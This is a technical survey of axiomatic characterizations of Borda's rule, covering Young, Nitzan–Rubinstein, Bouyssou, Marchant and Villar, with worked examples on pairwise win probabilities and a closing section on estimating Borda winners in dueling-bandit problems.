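These theorems leave the choice of points open. Plurality satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity just as Borda's rule does. Young's 1974 theorem removes this freedom. For any fixed number of alternatives, Borda's rule is the only way of choosing winners that satisfies

- neutrality;
- reinforcement;
- faithfulness: with one voter, that voter's first choice wins; and
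- cancellation: if every pair is tied, all alternatives win.

The two elections that earlier separated plurality from Borda's rule also show the effect of cancellation. One has the ballots abc and cba, and the other has bac and cab. If first place earns 1 point, second place s and last place 0, then a, b and c get 1, 2s and 1 points in the first election, and 2s, 1 and 1 in the second. Every pair is tied in both elections, so cancellation requires the three totals to be equal, which means s must be one half.

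A similar exchange proves the result for any number of alternatives. Suppose one ballot has x in place k and y just below it, while another has y in place j and x just below it. Swapping x and y on both ballots leaves the pairwise matrix unchanged, because the two voters' changes cancel and no other pairwise preference changes.

Write s_k for the points for place k. Before the swap, x's total minus y's total on these two ballots is

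(s_k − s_{k+1}) − (s_j − s_{j+1}).

The swap changes the sign of the difference but not its size. A rule whose result depends only on the pairwise matrix cannot reverse x and y, so the difference must be zero. The step from place k to the next therefore equals the step from place j to the next. Since k and j can be any places, all steps are equal. This makes Borda's rule, up to rescaling, the only positional rule computable from win probabilities, apart from its exact reverse and a permanent tie.

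With four or more alternatives, testing a positional rule on a ballot and its reverse is not enough to single out Borda. Points of 3, 2.5, 0.5 and 0 pass this test, because every alternative totals 3. But on the ballots xyzw and zyxw, x gets 3.5 points and y gets 5. Swapping x and y on both ballots reverses those totals without changing the pairwise matrix, so the totals cannot be computed from the matrix alone.

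Young's list does not mention anonymity because reinforcement and cancellation imply it. 長久 (Nagahisa, 2022) shows how in *ボルダルールの公理化定理に関して*, a Japanese reconstruction of Young's proof. The margin of a over b is the number of voters who prefer a minus the number who prefer b. Suppose two electorates have the same margins, and a third holds the reverse of every ballot in the first. Combining the third with either of the others ties every pair. By cancellation and reinforcement, all three together must elect the same winners as the first alone and the same winners as the second alone, so the first two have the same winners.

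The result then depends only on the pairwise margins, so it doesn't matter who cast which ballot. Reinforcement also implies that copying the whole electorate doesn't change the result, so the result depends only on the shares of voters who prefer each alternative to each other one, which are the entries of the pairwise matrix.

### Removing the cycles

It remains to explain why the matrix matters only through its row averages. Consider margins that form a single cycle, with a ahead of b, b ahead of c and c ahead of a, all by the same amount. Neutrality forces a tie, by the same symmetry as in Maskin's proof, and reinforcement then allows removing the cycle from any larger profile without changing the result. K alternatives have K(K−1)/2 pairwise margins, and 長久's proof shows that combinations of such cycles account for all but K−1 dimensions of the space of margins. The Borda scores account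 for the remaining K−1, since their sum is fixed.

The margins in the three-action example from the first section split this way. In terms of win probabilities, each margin is 2P − 1, and the scores, wins minus losses, are 0.48 for a, 0.52 for b and −1.00 for c. The difference between two actions' scores, divided by K, is the part of their margin that comes from the scores.

| Pair | Margin | Part from the scores | Cyclic part |
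|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.28 | −0.013 | 0.293 |
| b over c | 0.80 | 0.507 | 0.293 |
| c over a | −0.20 | −0.493 | 0.293 |

Action a is the Condorcet winner, but its lead over b comes entirely from the cycle. Without the cycle, b is slightly ahead, which agrees with the Borda scores. The faithfulness axiom then excludes the reversed Borda rule and the rule that always declares a tie, both of which satisfy the other axioms.

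A supporter of Condorcet has reason to object to this step. In an earlier example, three voters had the ballot abc and two had bca, so a was the Condorcet winner, by 3 votes to 2 against each rival. Suppose six more voters join them, two for each of the ballots bac, acb and cba. If only these six voted, anonymity and neutrality would force a three-way tie between the candidates, so under reinforcement adding them cannot change the winner. But with all eleven voters, b beats a by 6 votes to 5 and c by 7 to 4, so b becomes the Condorcet winner.

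Therefore, no anonymous and neutral rule can both elect every Condorcet winner and satisfy reinforcement for winners. Borda's rule elects b both times, by 7 points to 6 and then by 13 to 12. Accepting reinforcement means accepting that the six voters supply no evidence about a and b, although four of them prefer b. This is a substantial commitment, which the case of the merging districts does not reveal because it leaves out how each district reached its result.

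Whether a rule satisfies reinforcement can depend on whether the axiom concerns winners or whole rankings. John Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise judgements. It depends only on the pairwise matrix and always puts a Condorcet winner first. Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, explains that Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement for whole rankings but not for winners. In the example above, it gives the ranking abc for the five voters and a tie among bac, acb and cba for the six. The two groups share a possible winner, a, but no complete ranking, so reinforcement for rankings does not apply.

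Lederer derives Kemeny's rule and all positional rules from a shared set of axioms that includes this form of reinforcement. The two kinds of rule differ when some alternatives are unavailable. Positional rules, as Lederer defines them, still count points from the full ballots, so the order of the remaining alternatives never changes. Kemeny's rule ignores the unavailable alternatives, which may change the order of the others.

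Another response is to keep Borda scores but apply them repeatedly. Baldwin's rule removes the alternatives with the lowest score, recalculates the scores among those left, and repeats. Nanson's rule removes every alternative at or below the average, and a strict version removes only those below it. A Condorcet winner always scores above average, so it survives every round. Smith had already observed that points systems applied in successive eliminations violate reinforcement. In the eleven-voter example, all three rules remove c first, but then a wins among the original five voters and b wins among all eleven.

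In a paper dated August 2026, Goto and Nakada adapt Young's axioms to such procedures. They keep neutrality and cancellation but apply reinforcement only to the alternatives removed in the current round. They also weaken faithfulness to require only that a single voter's favourite survive the first round. A fifth axiom requires the rule to rank the survivors as if the removed alternatives had never been candidates. In each round, the rules that satisfy all five axioms remove every alternative whose score is at or below a cutoff, which is never above the average score. All of these rules elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, although none of the axioms mentions Condorcet winners. Further axioms distinguish the three rules. The one for Baldwin's rule requires that if two groups would both remove some of the same alternatives, the combined group removes exactly the alternatives they share.

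### Nitzan and Rubinstein's theorem

Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981), in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, drop the assumption that voters have rankings. Each voter judges every pair without ties, and the judgements may form cycles. They compare this to a tournament with several rounds, in which every player meets every other once per round and no game ends in a draw. The results of a round need not be transitive. Borda's rule ranks the players by total wins.

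Faithfulness does not fit this setting well, because a voter who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a has no favourite. Nitzan and Rubinstein replace it with strong monotonicity. If a ranks at least as high as b, and one voter who preferred a third alternative c to a switches to preferring a to c, then a must rank above b. They prove that Borda's rule is the only ranking method that satisfies this axiom together with neutrality, reinforcement and cancellation.

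The proof starts by letting −P be the profile P with every judgement reversed. If a ranks above b in P, then b must rank above a in −P. Otherwise reinforcement would put a above b in the combined profile. But combining P and −P ties every pair, so cancellation requires a and b to tie.

The ranking therefore depends only on the margins. Suppose P and Q have the same margins, but c ranks at least as high as d in P while d ranks above c in Q. Then c ranks above d in −Q, so by reinforcement c ranks above d when P and −Q are combined. But every pair is tied in the combined profile, which is a contradiction.

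Next, Nitzan and Rubinstein show that when there is only one voter, the order of a and b does not depend on comparisons between other alternatives. Let P and Q be two single-voter profiles that differ only in whether c beats d, and suppose the rule orders a and b differently in the two, with a above b in P. Then a is above b in −Q too, and so also in P and −Q combined. But in the combined profile, all margins cancel except the one between c and d. Exchanging a and b does not change this margin, so neutrality requires a and b to tie, again a contradiction.

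The single-voter case now reduces to a result from Rubinstein's 1980 paper on ranking the players in one tournament: neutrality, strong monotonicity and this independence property imply a ranking by number of wins. The three-player case shows why. If the results form a cycle, neutrality makes all three players tie. Otherwise, some player x beats both y and z, and y beats z. These results differ from a cycle only in the game between x and z. Since x and y tie in the cycle, changing that game to a win for x puts x above y, by strong monotonicity. Player y must also rank above z. If z were level with y or higher, changing the same game back to a win for z would put z above y in the cycle, where they must tie.

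The last step extends the result from one voter to many. Suppose a has at least as many total wins as b. Nitzan and Rubinstein redistribute the judgements among the voters, without changing the total for any pair, until a has at least as many wins as b with every voter. This leaves the margins, and therefore the ranking, unchanged. Applied to each voter alone, the rule now ranks a at least as high as b, so by reinforcement it does the same for the whole profile.

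The redistribution requires allowing voters to have cyclic preferences. In the election with ballots abc and cba, a has two wins with the first voter and none with the second, while b has one with each. If the voters exchange their judgements on a and c, the first prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and the second has the opposite cycle. Every alternative then has one win with each voter, but neither voter's preferences form a ranking.

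Both theorems need all four of their axioms. Young did not discuss whether his axioms were independent, but for each one 長久 gives a rule that violates it and satisfies the other three. With only two alternatives, neutrality is unnecessary. Nitzan and Rubinstein give such rules for their own axioms. The table uses 長久's squared scores as the example for cancellation in both columns because they violate only that axiom in either setting.

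| Axiom violated | Rule for choosing winners, against Young's list | Ranking rule, against Nitzan and Rubinstein's list |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Borda's rule, with a fixed order to break ties unless all alternatives tie | Wins minus losses, multiplied by a different fixed number for each alternative |
| Reinforcement | One voter's favourite if there is one voter, otherwise a tie among all | Number of rivals that an alternative beats or ties by majority, with total wins to break ties |
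| Faithfulness or strong monotonicity | Borda's rule reversed | Borda's rule reversed |
| Cancellation | Each voter's Borda points, squared and then added | Each voter's number of wins, squared and then added |

### From judgements to win probabilities

The voters that Nitzan and Rubinstein assume can produce any matrix of rational win probabilities. Fifty voters reproduce the matrix of the three-action example exactly if 32 prefer a to b, 30 prefer a to c, and 45 prefer b to c. It does not matter which voters hold which preferences, because no voter has to be consistent across pairs. A win probability of one half needs no special treatment, because half the voters can prefer each action.

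Some matrices of pairwise win probabilities cannot come from any collection of rankings. A ranking can agree with at most two of the judgements a over b, b over c and c over a, so the shares of rankings that agree with each judgement add up to at most 2. If a matrix gives each judgement a probability of 0.7, the sum is 2.1, and no collection of rankings could have produced it.

Matrices computed from outcomes, like those in the first section, always stay within this limit. If we draw one outcome for each action and sort the actions from best to worst, breaking ties at random, we get a ranking. Many rankings drawn this way together reproduce all the win probabilities. The difference between the two theorems therefore matters mainly when the probabilities come from direct comparisons, especially if different people judge different pairs.

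With an extra assumption, Young's theorem also covers win-probability matrices that no set of rankings can produce. 長久 shows that rankings can produce some positive multiple of any table of rational margins. The construction combines pairs of ballots such as abcd and dcab, which put a two votes ahead of b and tie every other pair. For example, rankings cannot produce a cycle of 0.7s, but they can produce a cycle of 0.6s, whose margins are half as large. Young's theorem therefore covers the 0.7 cycle if we assume that the result stays the same when every win probability moves the same fraction of the way towards one half. The axioms already imply this for electorates with rankings, because adding a group of voters that ties on every pair has that effect. For a matrix that rankings cannot produce, it is a separate assumption, which Nitzan and Rubinstein's theorem does not need.

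Their theorem requires every voter to judge every pair. When some pairs receive more comparisons than others, pooling the raw counts can break reinforcement. Suppose a and b are tied with each other in two groups, and the groups compare them with c as follows:

| | First group | Second group | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| a's wins over c | 9 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 36 of 100 |
| b's wins over c | 72 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 74 of 100 |

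The Borda score of a is higher than b's in both groups, 0.70 to 0.65 in the first and 0.40 to 0.35 in the second. In the pooled data, b leads by 0.62 to 0.43 because most of b's comparisons with c were in the group where c did badly. Averaging the two groups' win probabilities, instead of pooling their counts, keeps a ahead by 0.55 to 0.50.

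## 1992 to 2000: axioms for pairwise matrices, and whether score differences mean anything

Reinforcement compares the results of two groups of voters, so it does not apply when the only information is one table of numbers with no record of who judged what. *Ranking methods based on valued preference relations* (Bouyssou, 1992) gives axioms for this case. Its table assigns each ordered pair of alternatives a number R(a, b) between 0 and 1, which measures the support for the claim that a is at least as good as b. The number could be a share of voters, or the combined weight of the criteria that favour a. R(a, b) and R(b, a) need not sum to 1. Bouyssou's *A note on the sum of differences choice function* explains that such numbers often come from poor and conflicting information, so both may be low.

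Bouyssou proves that only one way of ranking the alternatives satisfies three axioms. It ranks them by wins minus losses, the sum of R(a, c) − R(c, a) over all rivals c. The axioms are

- neutrality;
- strong monotonicity: if a ranks at least as high as b, then raising R(a, c) or lowering R(c, a) for any rival c puts a strictly above b; and
- independence of circuits: adding the same amount to every entry around a closed loop of two or three alternatives leaves the ranking unchanged, as long as all entries stay between 0 and 1.

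A loop of two consists of R(a, b) and R(b, a), so the last axiom implies that only the difference between those entries matters. A loop of three consists of R(a, b), R(b, c) and R(c, a).

### A circuit in numbers

Adding 0.1 to the win probabilities P(a≻b), P(b≻c) and P(c≻a) also subtracts 0.1 from their complements, P(b≻a), P(c≻b) and P(a≻c). In Bouyssou's terms, this combines two moves, one around the loop and one around its reverse. The table shows this change applied to the three-action example from the first section, and then a change of 0.15 in the other direction.

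| | Original | Loop raised by 0.1 | Loop lowered by 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(a≻b) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| P(b≻c) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| P(c≻a) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Borda score of a | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Borda score of b | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Borda score of c | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Condorcet winner | a | none | b |

Each action gains against one rival exactly what it loses against the other, so the scores stay the same, but the Condorcet winner changes. A method independent of circuits must give the same ranking in all three columns, so it cannot put the Condorcet winner alone in first place every time. Reinforcement for winners led to the same conflict in the eleven-voter example, but here the conflict arises without any voters.

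### How the proof works

Bouyssou first shows that if two tables give every alternative the same score, a series of loop changes turns one into the other. Suppose R(a, b) is higher in the first table than in the second. Since a's score is the same in both, some other entry involving a must differ to compensate. That entry also involves another alternative, whose score must balance too. The number of alternatives is finite, so following these differences eventually produces a loop. Shifting the entries around this loop brings at least one to its value in the second table, and the process repeats until the tables match. Bouyssou then breaks each long loop into loops of two or three alternatives, taking small steps wherever a large one would push an entry below 0 or above 1.

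Now suppose a and b have equal scores. Swapping their names produces a table in which every alternative has the same score as before, so by independence of circuits the ranking stays the same. But neutrality requires a and b to trade places in the ranking, so they must tie.

If a has a higher score than b, Bouyssou worsens a's results and improves b's until their scores are equal and the two tie. By strong monotonicity, undoing these changes puts a above b.

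### When the two entries must sum to 1

The theorem is about methods that can rank any table of numbers between 0 and 1. It also holds for methods that only rank tables of win probabilities, because the proof still works with small changes. This needs checking because win probabilities form a much smaller set of tables, and more methods can satisfy the axioms on a smaller set.

Loops of two are impossible here, because P(a≻b) and P(b≻a) must sum to 1 and so can't both rise. Longer loops therefore have to be split into triangles alone. For example, a loop through a, b, c and d splits into the triangles a, b, c and a, c, d. The first triangle lowers P(a≻c) and the second raises it by the same amount. If P(a≻c) is too low to subtract that amount, the second triangle can be applied first. If each step is at most one half, at least one of the two orders keeps P(a≻c) between 0 and 1. Loops of any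 length can be split in the same way, one triangle at a time.

The last part of the proof becomes simpler. If a scores higher than b, lowering all of a's win probabilities towards 0 eventually makes their scores equal. The two are then ranked equal, and restoring a's probabilities puts a ahead.

One of Bouyssou's examples does fail when the entries for each pair sum to 1. To show that the first two axioms do not imply the third, he squares every entry before subtracting losses from wins. But p² − (1−p)² equals 2p − 1, so with such entries this method is the same as ordinary wins minus losses. Summing only the squared wins works instead. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.5 and each beats c with probability 0.7, so that a and b tie. Now add 0.1 to the probabilities that a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. The win probabilities become 0.6 and 0.6 for a, and 0.4 and 0.8 for b. The sums of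 squares are 0.72 and 0.80, so b moves ahead of a although their Borda scores are still equal.

### What ignoring cycles gives up

The difference between two Borda scores combines a direct comparison with indirect ones:

(K−1)·[B(a) − B(b)] = [P(a≻b) − P(b≻a)] + Σ [P(a≻c) − P(b≻c)],

where the sum runs over every third alternative c. Dejaegere describes the scores of PROMETHEE II, a method for choosing between options on several criteria, as a combination of this kind. PROMETHEE II ranks by wins minus losses. In the three-action example, the direct part favours a by 0.28 and the indirect part favours b by 0.30, so b leads by 0.02 before division by K−1.

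Whether the two parts should offset each other depends on why they disagree. Suppose each action has a fixed strength, and each margin is the difference between two strengths plus an independent error of the same typical size. The least-squares estimates of the strengths then rank the actions by Borda score, and the cyclic part of the table is an estimate of the errors. Ignoring the cyclic part is an advantage in this case, because the indirect comparisons provide evidence about a and b that their head-to-head result alone does not.

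In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the cycle is not an error. Each option always beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three have a Borda score of one half, the same as three options that always tie. Against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, the expected score is one half in both cases. Against an opponent who usually plays scissors, rock is by far the best choice, but you can't tell this from the Borda scores. The cyclic part is therefore useful only to someone who knows that some rivals are more likely than others.

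Barberà, Bossert and Moreno-Ternero (2022), in *Wine rankings and the Borda method*, give an example of an expert who prefers wine x to y, y to z and z to x. This expert adds zero to every wine's total, as if all three wines had seemed equally good. Barberà et al. consider it an advantage that Borda's method can process such judgements, since tasters may not be able to give consistent rankings reliably.

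Barberà and Bossert (2021), in *Opinion aggregation*, turn the disregard for cycles into an axiom about counts. Their data are single judgements that one alternative is better than another, with no record of who made them. The axiom lets us replace one judgement for x over y and one for y over z with a single judgement for x over z. If x and z are the same alternative, the two judgements cancel. A three-way cycle therefore disappears, because the first two judgements merge into x over z, which then cancels against z over x. Ranking by wins minus losses is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with transitivity of the result and a monotonicity condition. The axiom is more plausible if every judgement deserves equal weight than if some express much stronger preferences than others.

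*Evaluating the Promethee ii Ranking Quality* defends the method and measures what it leaves unused. For every pair in which i ranks above j, and for each alternative k, the defence adds the support for i over k to the support for k over j. In the grand total, an alternative's wins count once for each alternative ranked below it, and its losses once for each alternative ranked above it. Ranking by wins minus losses therefore maximises this total.

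*Evaluating the Promethee ii Ranking Quality* (2025) measures the share of a table's total that one can remove, without changing any score, by subtracting the smaller entry in each pair from both entries. In the three-action example, the entries add up to 3 and the subtraction leaves 0.28 + 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.28, so the share removed is 57%. In tests on random data with up to 20 alternatives, also removing longer loops usually reduced the remainder by only about 1%.

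That small figure does not show that cycles rarely affect the result, because the tests looked only for closed loops of net wins. The three actions have no such loop, since a beats both b and c, and b beats c. But the cyclic part of their margins accounts for about a third of the sum of the squared margins, and it is the reason a leads b head-to-head.

### The scale of the entries

Independence of circuits treats an increase from 0.40 to 0.50 as equal to an increase from 0.90 to 1.00. Bouyssou stresses that his method therefore depends on the sizes of the entries and does not suit tables in which only their order has meaning. Squaring the odds of every win, for example, turns a probability p into p²/(p² + (1−p)²), which preserves the order of all the entries and keeps the sum for each pair at 1. In the three-action example, 0.64 becomes 0.76, 0.60 becomes 0.69 and 0.90 becomes 0.99. The Borda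 scores are then 0.73 for a and 0.61 for b, so a overtakes b for first place.

Unlike an average of credibility grades, an average of win probabilities can be interpreted as the chance of beating a random rival. This is a reason to prefer the original scale for win probabilities.

### Marchant on differences between scores

Bouyssou's theorem, like Young's and that of Nitzan and Rubinstein, characterizes a ranking or a choice. None of the three can distinguish the Borda score from its square, which puts the alternatives in the same order. The difference matters when a procedure divides a budget in proportion to the scores, or weighs a small loss on one decision against a large gain on another, but not when it only picks the action with the highest score.

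Thierry Marchant's early work also concerned rankings. Marchant (1996) extended Borda's method to groups in which each person supplies a table of graded preferences. In *Cardinality and the Borda score* (1998), he noted that most theoretical papers used the score only to derive a ranking, while some practical papers implicitly relied on the differences between scores. He then characterized Borda's rule in a way that gives those differences a role.

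Marchant (2000), in *Does the Borda rule provide more than a ranking?*, gives the example of a committee whose ballots give 107 points to x, 106 to y and 51 to z. Most people would hesitate to conclude that x is better than y, but would accept that z is the worst. They are comparing a difference of 1 with one of 55, which makes sense only if differences between Borda scores are meaningful. Marchant again derives the method from axioms and reports that they are very close to the classical ones.

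Chebotarev and Shamis list the axioms of his cardinal theorem as neutrality, cancellation, faithfulness and reinforcement. They share the names of Young's axioms but concern scores instead of winners. Reinforcement, for example, requires an alternative's score in a combined group to be the sum of its scores in the separate groups. The axioms imply that the scores must be Borda scores up to a positive affine change, which means multiplying all of them by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each.

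The reasoning follows Young's, but applies to differences between scores instead of the order of alternatives. As before, only the margins matter and cycles contribute nothing, so the difference between the new scores of a and b depends only on the Borda scores and adds up across groups. By neutrality, swapping a and b reverses the sign of this difference, and the same rule applies to every pair. The difference must therefore be a fixed multiple of the difference between their Borda scores, and faithfulness makes that multiple positive.

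The requirement that scores add across groups rules out the squared score. If an alternative has 2 points in one group and 3 in another, its total is 5, but the squares, 4 and 9, do not add up to 25. When the scores are averages instead of totals, the requirement makes the combined score an average weighted by group size.

An affine change of scale preserves the ratios between score differences but not the ratios between the scores themselves. If Marchant's totals use the modern points scale, they come from 88 voters, because each ballot awards three points. On Borda's original scale, the totals would be 195, 194 and 139. On both scales, x's lead over y is 1/55 of y's lead over z, but the ratio of x's total to z's falls from 2.1 on the modern scale to 1.4 on Borda's. The axioms therefore justify saying that one gap is much larger than another, but not that x is twice as good as z.

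They also do not specify how large a gap must be to matter. In the committee example, x scores 107 and y scores 106, so one voter who ranked x just above y could reverse their order in the final ranking by swapping them. Strong monotonicity rules out a threshold that would treat these scores as equal, because it requires even the smallest improvement to break a tie. Bouyssou's companion paper, which characterizes the choice of a best set instead of a ranking, shows that a weaker axiom allows such a threshold. If the axiom only requires a chosen alternative to stay chosen when it improves, a rule can select everything within a fixed distance of the highest score and still satisfy neutrality and independence of circuits.

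Lotteries can also give score differences a meaning. *The degree measure as utility function over positions in graphs and digraphs* (van den Brink and Rusinowska, 2022) starts from an agent's preferences over positions in weighted networks and over lotteries between those positions. It gives axioms under which a degree measure, a score based on the links at each position, is an expected utility function. If Borda scores were utilities in this sense, the agent would be indifferent between a position scoring 0.6 and an even chance of one scoring 0.8 or one scoring 0.4. Adding up ballots cannot establish this, because it depends on the agent's attitude to risk.

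### Recovering known values

Marchant's axioms leave the unit of measurement open, but Barzilai and Golany (1990) prove a result that determines it. They work on the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which derives weights for options from pairwise judgements. In its additive version, each judgement m(a, b) measures how far a exceeds b, so m(b, a) = −m(a, b).

As Chebotarev and Shamis present them, the axioms are neutrality, additivity and recovery. Additivity requires that the scores for the sum of two tables equal the sum of their scores. Recovery requires that if some values s satisfy m(a, b) = s(a) − s(b) for every pair, the method returns those values. Adding a constant to every value leaves the differences unchanged, so the values are required to sum to zero. Then the only method that satisfies the axioms is to average each row, counting m(a, a) as 0.

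The split of margins in the previous section gives a short proof. Any table is the sum of a table of exact differences and some three-way cycles. Recovery fixes the scores for the exact differences. In a cycle, neutrality gives the three members equal scores. It also gives the reversed cycle the same scores, because swapping two names reverses the cycle. A cycle and its reverse add up to a table of zeros, where every score is zero by recovery. By additivity, the two equal sets of scores sum to zero, so the scores for the cycle are zero. For the margins of the three-action example, the method returns 0.160 for a, 0.173 for b and −0.333 for c, which are each action's wins minus losses, divided by three.

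Recovery suits judgements on an unbounded scale better than it suits win probabilities. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.9 and b beats c with probability 0.9. Both margins are 0.8, so exact differences would require a margin of 1.6 between a and c, or a win probability of 1.3, which is impossible. A table of win probabilities with several one-sided contests can therefore rarely consist of exact differences, and when it does not, the axiom does not apply to it directly.

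Log odds have no upper limit, and applying the same axioms to them gives the average log odds instead of the Borda score. In the three-action example, both averages rank b first, a second and c third, but b's lead over a is 3% of its lead over c on the Borda scale and 15% on the log-odds scale. Additivity and recovery determine how to average the table, but not which numbers to put in it. Log odds also become infinite when one action always beats another, while Borda scores stay finite.

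### Deriving the average from equal sensitivity

Villar's working paper *An elementary algorithm to make quantitative assessments from multidimensional, unstructured, categorical data* (Universidad Pablo de Olavide, Seville) characterizes the numbers directly. His example is a panel that divides research funds between proposals. Each expert compares pairs of proposals on several qualities, such as originality and budget, and may declare a tie or decline to compare. Five axioms (independence, symmetry, uniformity, neutrality and a scale from 0 to 1) lead to a weighted average of the Borda scores for the separate qualities. With only one quality, this average is the Borda score itself.

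Suppose three alternatives, a, b and c, are compared on one quality, and a beats b with probability p and c with probability q. Independence requires a's value to depend only on a's row of the table, so it is some function f(p, q), regardless of how often b beats c.

Villar's neutrality, which is different from the axiom about relabelling, requires that an increase of a given size in a's win probability has the same effect on a's value whichever rival it comes against. Starting from f(0.6, 0.5), for example, adding 0.1 to either entry must have the same effect, so f(0.7, 0.5) = f(0.6, 0.6). We can therefore move win probability from one rival to another without changing the value, so f depends only on the total, p + q, and can be written as h(p + q).

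Uniformity requires two successive increases of the same size against the same rival to have equal effects, so h rises by equal amounts over equal steps. Because Villar also does not allow negative values, h must be a straight line, h(t) = ct + d. The same argument applies to K alternatives, where t is the sum of wins, W(a), which runs from 0 to K−1.

The scale axiom fixes both constants. An alternative that loses every comparison must have the value 0, so d = 0. One that wins every comparison must have the value 1, so c(K−1) = 1. The value of a is therefore

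W(a)/(K−1) = B(a).

In the three-action example, a's total of 1.24 out of a possible 2 gives a score of 0.62. Raising a's win probability against either rival by 0.01 raises that score by 0.005.

This derivation did not use symmetry, which requires alternatives with identical rows to have equal values. With one quality, the other four axioms imply symmetry. With several qualities, symmetry prevents the panel from judging one proposal mainly on originality and another mainly on budget. Uniformity excludes the squared Borda score, which satisfies the other four axioms.

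The assumption most open to challenge is equal sensitivity to every rival, since a win against a strong opponent may seem to deserve more credit than a win against a weak one. Villar compares his formula with the Borda–Condorcet rule of Herrero and Villar, which weights each win by the value of the defeated rival and divides the total by the alternative's own losses. Each value depends on the others, so one has to solve for them together. Scaled to sum to 1, the values for the three actions are 0.45 for a, 0.40 for b and 0.15 for c. This reverses the Borda order of a and b, because a's clearest advantage over b is in their direct contest, while b gains most from beating the weak action c.

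Villar's method and wins minus losses also differ when comparisons are missing, because Villar counts each missing comparison as a failure to win. Suppose x wins half of its comparisons and the judges decline to make the rest, while y wins three quarters and loses one quarter. Both have wins minus losses of one half, but Villar's values are 0.50 for x and 0.75 for y. Barberà and Bossert argue for wins minus losses in such cases. In their example, x and y each beat z once, but z also beats y twice. Counting wins alone ties x and y, although y has two defeats and x has none. When every pair has a complete set of judgements, the two methods rank the options the same way.

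Villar applies his formula to the 66 countries that the United Nations classes as having very high human development. He compares them pair by pair on health, education and material wellbeing, and sets the highest value to 100. The values then span 85.6 points, compared with 16.8 for the official Human Development Index, and the United States rises from 21st place to 6th. Hong Kong is one point behind Switzerland on the official index but 16 points behind on Villar's scale. A country's value on his scale depends on how many others it surpasses on each measure, so a small improvement can add many points where countries are close together and none where they are far apart.

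## 2013 to 2019: estimating the score from samples and using it in game search

The results so far assume that the table of win probabilities is known. A program that plays a game or ranks web pages has to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of trials. Computer scientists study this as the dueling bandit problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of K actions and receives a random reward with an unknown mean. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner chooses two actions each time and sees only which one wins. For example, a search engine can observe which of two ranking methods produced the result that a user clicked, without asking the user to grade either.

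Most early work on dueling bandits looked for the Condorcet winner. *Generic Exploration and K-Armed Voting Bandits* (Urvoy, Clerot and colleagues, 2013) extended the problem to a crowd with varied preferences, and later papers cite it for the idea of looking for the Borda winner instead.

### Sampling a random opponent

If option a plays one duel against an opponent drawn uniformly at random, and the learner records 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected value of this record is B(a), so a single duel gives an unbiased estimate of the Borda score.

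Averaging more records reduces the error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that the average of m independent records between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2mε²). Setting this probability to δ and solving for m gives

m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating one score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence requires no more than 738 duels, however many actions are on the list. Halving the error quadruples that number. If all K estimates must be accurate at once, the 2 in the logarithm becomes 2K. With ten actions, that means 1,199 duels for each action, or 11,990 in total.

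A fixed schedule can halve this total, because each duel gives a record for both actions. If each of the 45 pairs meets 134 times, every action has 1,206 records after only 6,030 duels. At that point, each estimated win probability can still be off by up to about 0.12 at 95% confidence. Estimating all 45 to within 0.05 would take about 67,500 duels. Estimating a Borda score takes far fewer because the score is an average of win probabilities, and the errors in the separate estimates partly cancel.

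Drawing a random opponent can itself be difficult. In *Combinatorial Pure Exploration for Dueling Bandits*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2020) consider a committee that must assign candidates to positions, where each duel compares two candidates for one position. Each alternative is a whole assignment, and its Borda score is its average result against all possible assignments. The number of assignments can grow exponentially, so listing them all to draw one is impractical. Chen and colleagues use a faster sampler that draws almost uniformly, and they adjust the algorithm for the small resulting bias.

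### Finding the Borda winner

A duel against a random opponent works like one pull of a slot machine whose mean reward is B(a). Any algorithm that finds the best arm of an ordinary bandit can therefore find the Borda winner. Such algorithms try every action, drop those that are clearly behind, and spend the remaining trials on the close contenders. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of duels they need is the sum of

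1 / [B(a*) − B(i)]²

over all actions i other than the Borda winner a*. If every gap is at least some fixed size, the total grows in proportion to K.

This reduction is so simple that some researchers considered the problem trivial. Jamieson and colleagues proved in *Sparse Dueling Bandits* that the reduction is close to the best possible. When there are at least four actions and all win probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, any algorithm that finds the Borda winner with probability 1−δ, for δ up to 0.15, needs an average of at least ln(1/(2δ))/90 times the same sum in comparisons.

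They also argued that Condorcet winners are harder to find, because the best upper bounds known in 2015 grew at least with the square of K. The learner can avoid this growth if it knows in advance a margin by which the Condorcet winner beats every rival. It can then run a knockout tournament of only K−1 matches, with enough duels in each match for the Condorcet winner to survive every round with high probability.

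Whether the Borda winner or the Condorcet winner is easier to find depends on the table. In the three-action example from the first section, a and b have Borda scores of 0.62 and 0.63, so telling them apart means estimating each score to within 0.005. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 88,000 duels for each action at 95% confidence. About 330 duels are enough to check, with the same confidence, that a beats both rivals. The Borda winner is easier to find in the ten-option example, where one option beats all the others with probability 0.51 and another has a Borda score of 0.94. Identifying the Borda winner there takes 64 duels per option, while confirming the Condorcet winner takes about 29,000 against each rival.

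Problems with equal gaps between scores can differ in difficulty, because the learner may know something about the pattern of win probabilities in the table. Suppose two leading actions have the same results against all but one of 98 rivals, and their win probabilities against that rival differ by 0.2. With random opponents, the learner has to detect a difference of 0.002 between the averages, which takes about two million duels for each action. If it knew which rival to use, it would need only about 220 for each. Without knowing, it could still search all 98 rivals for a difference of that size in about 350,000 duels in total.

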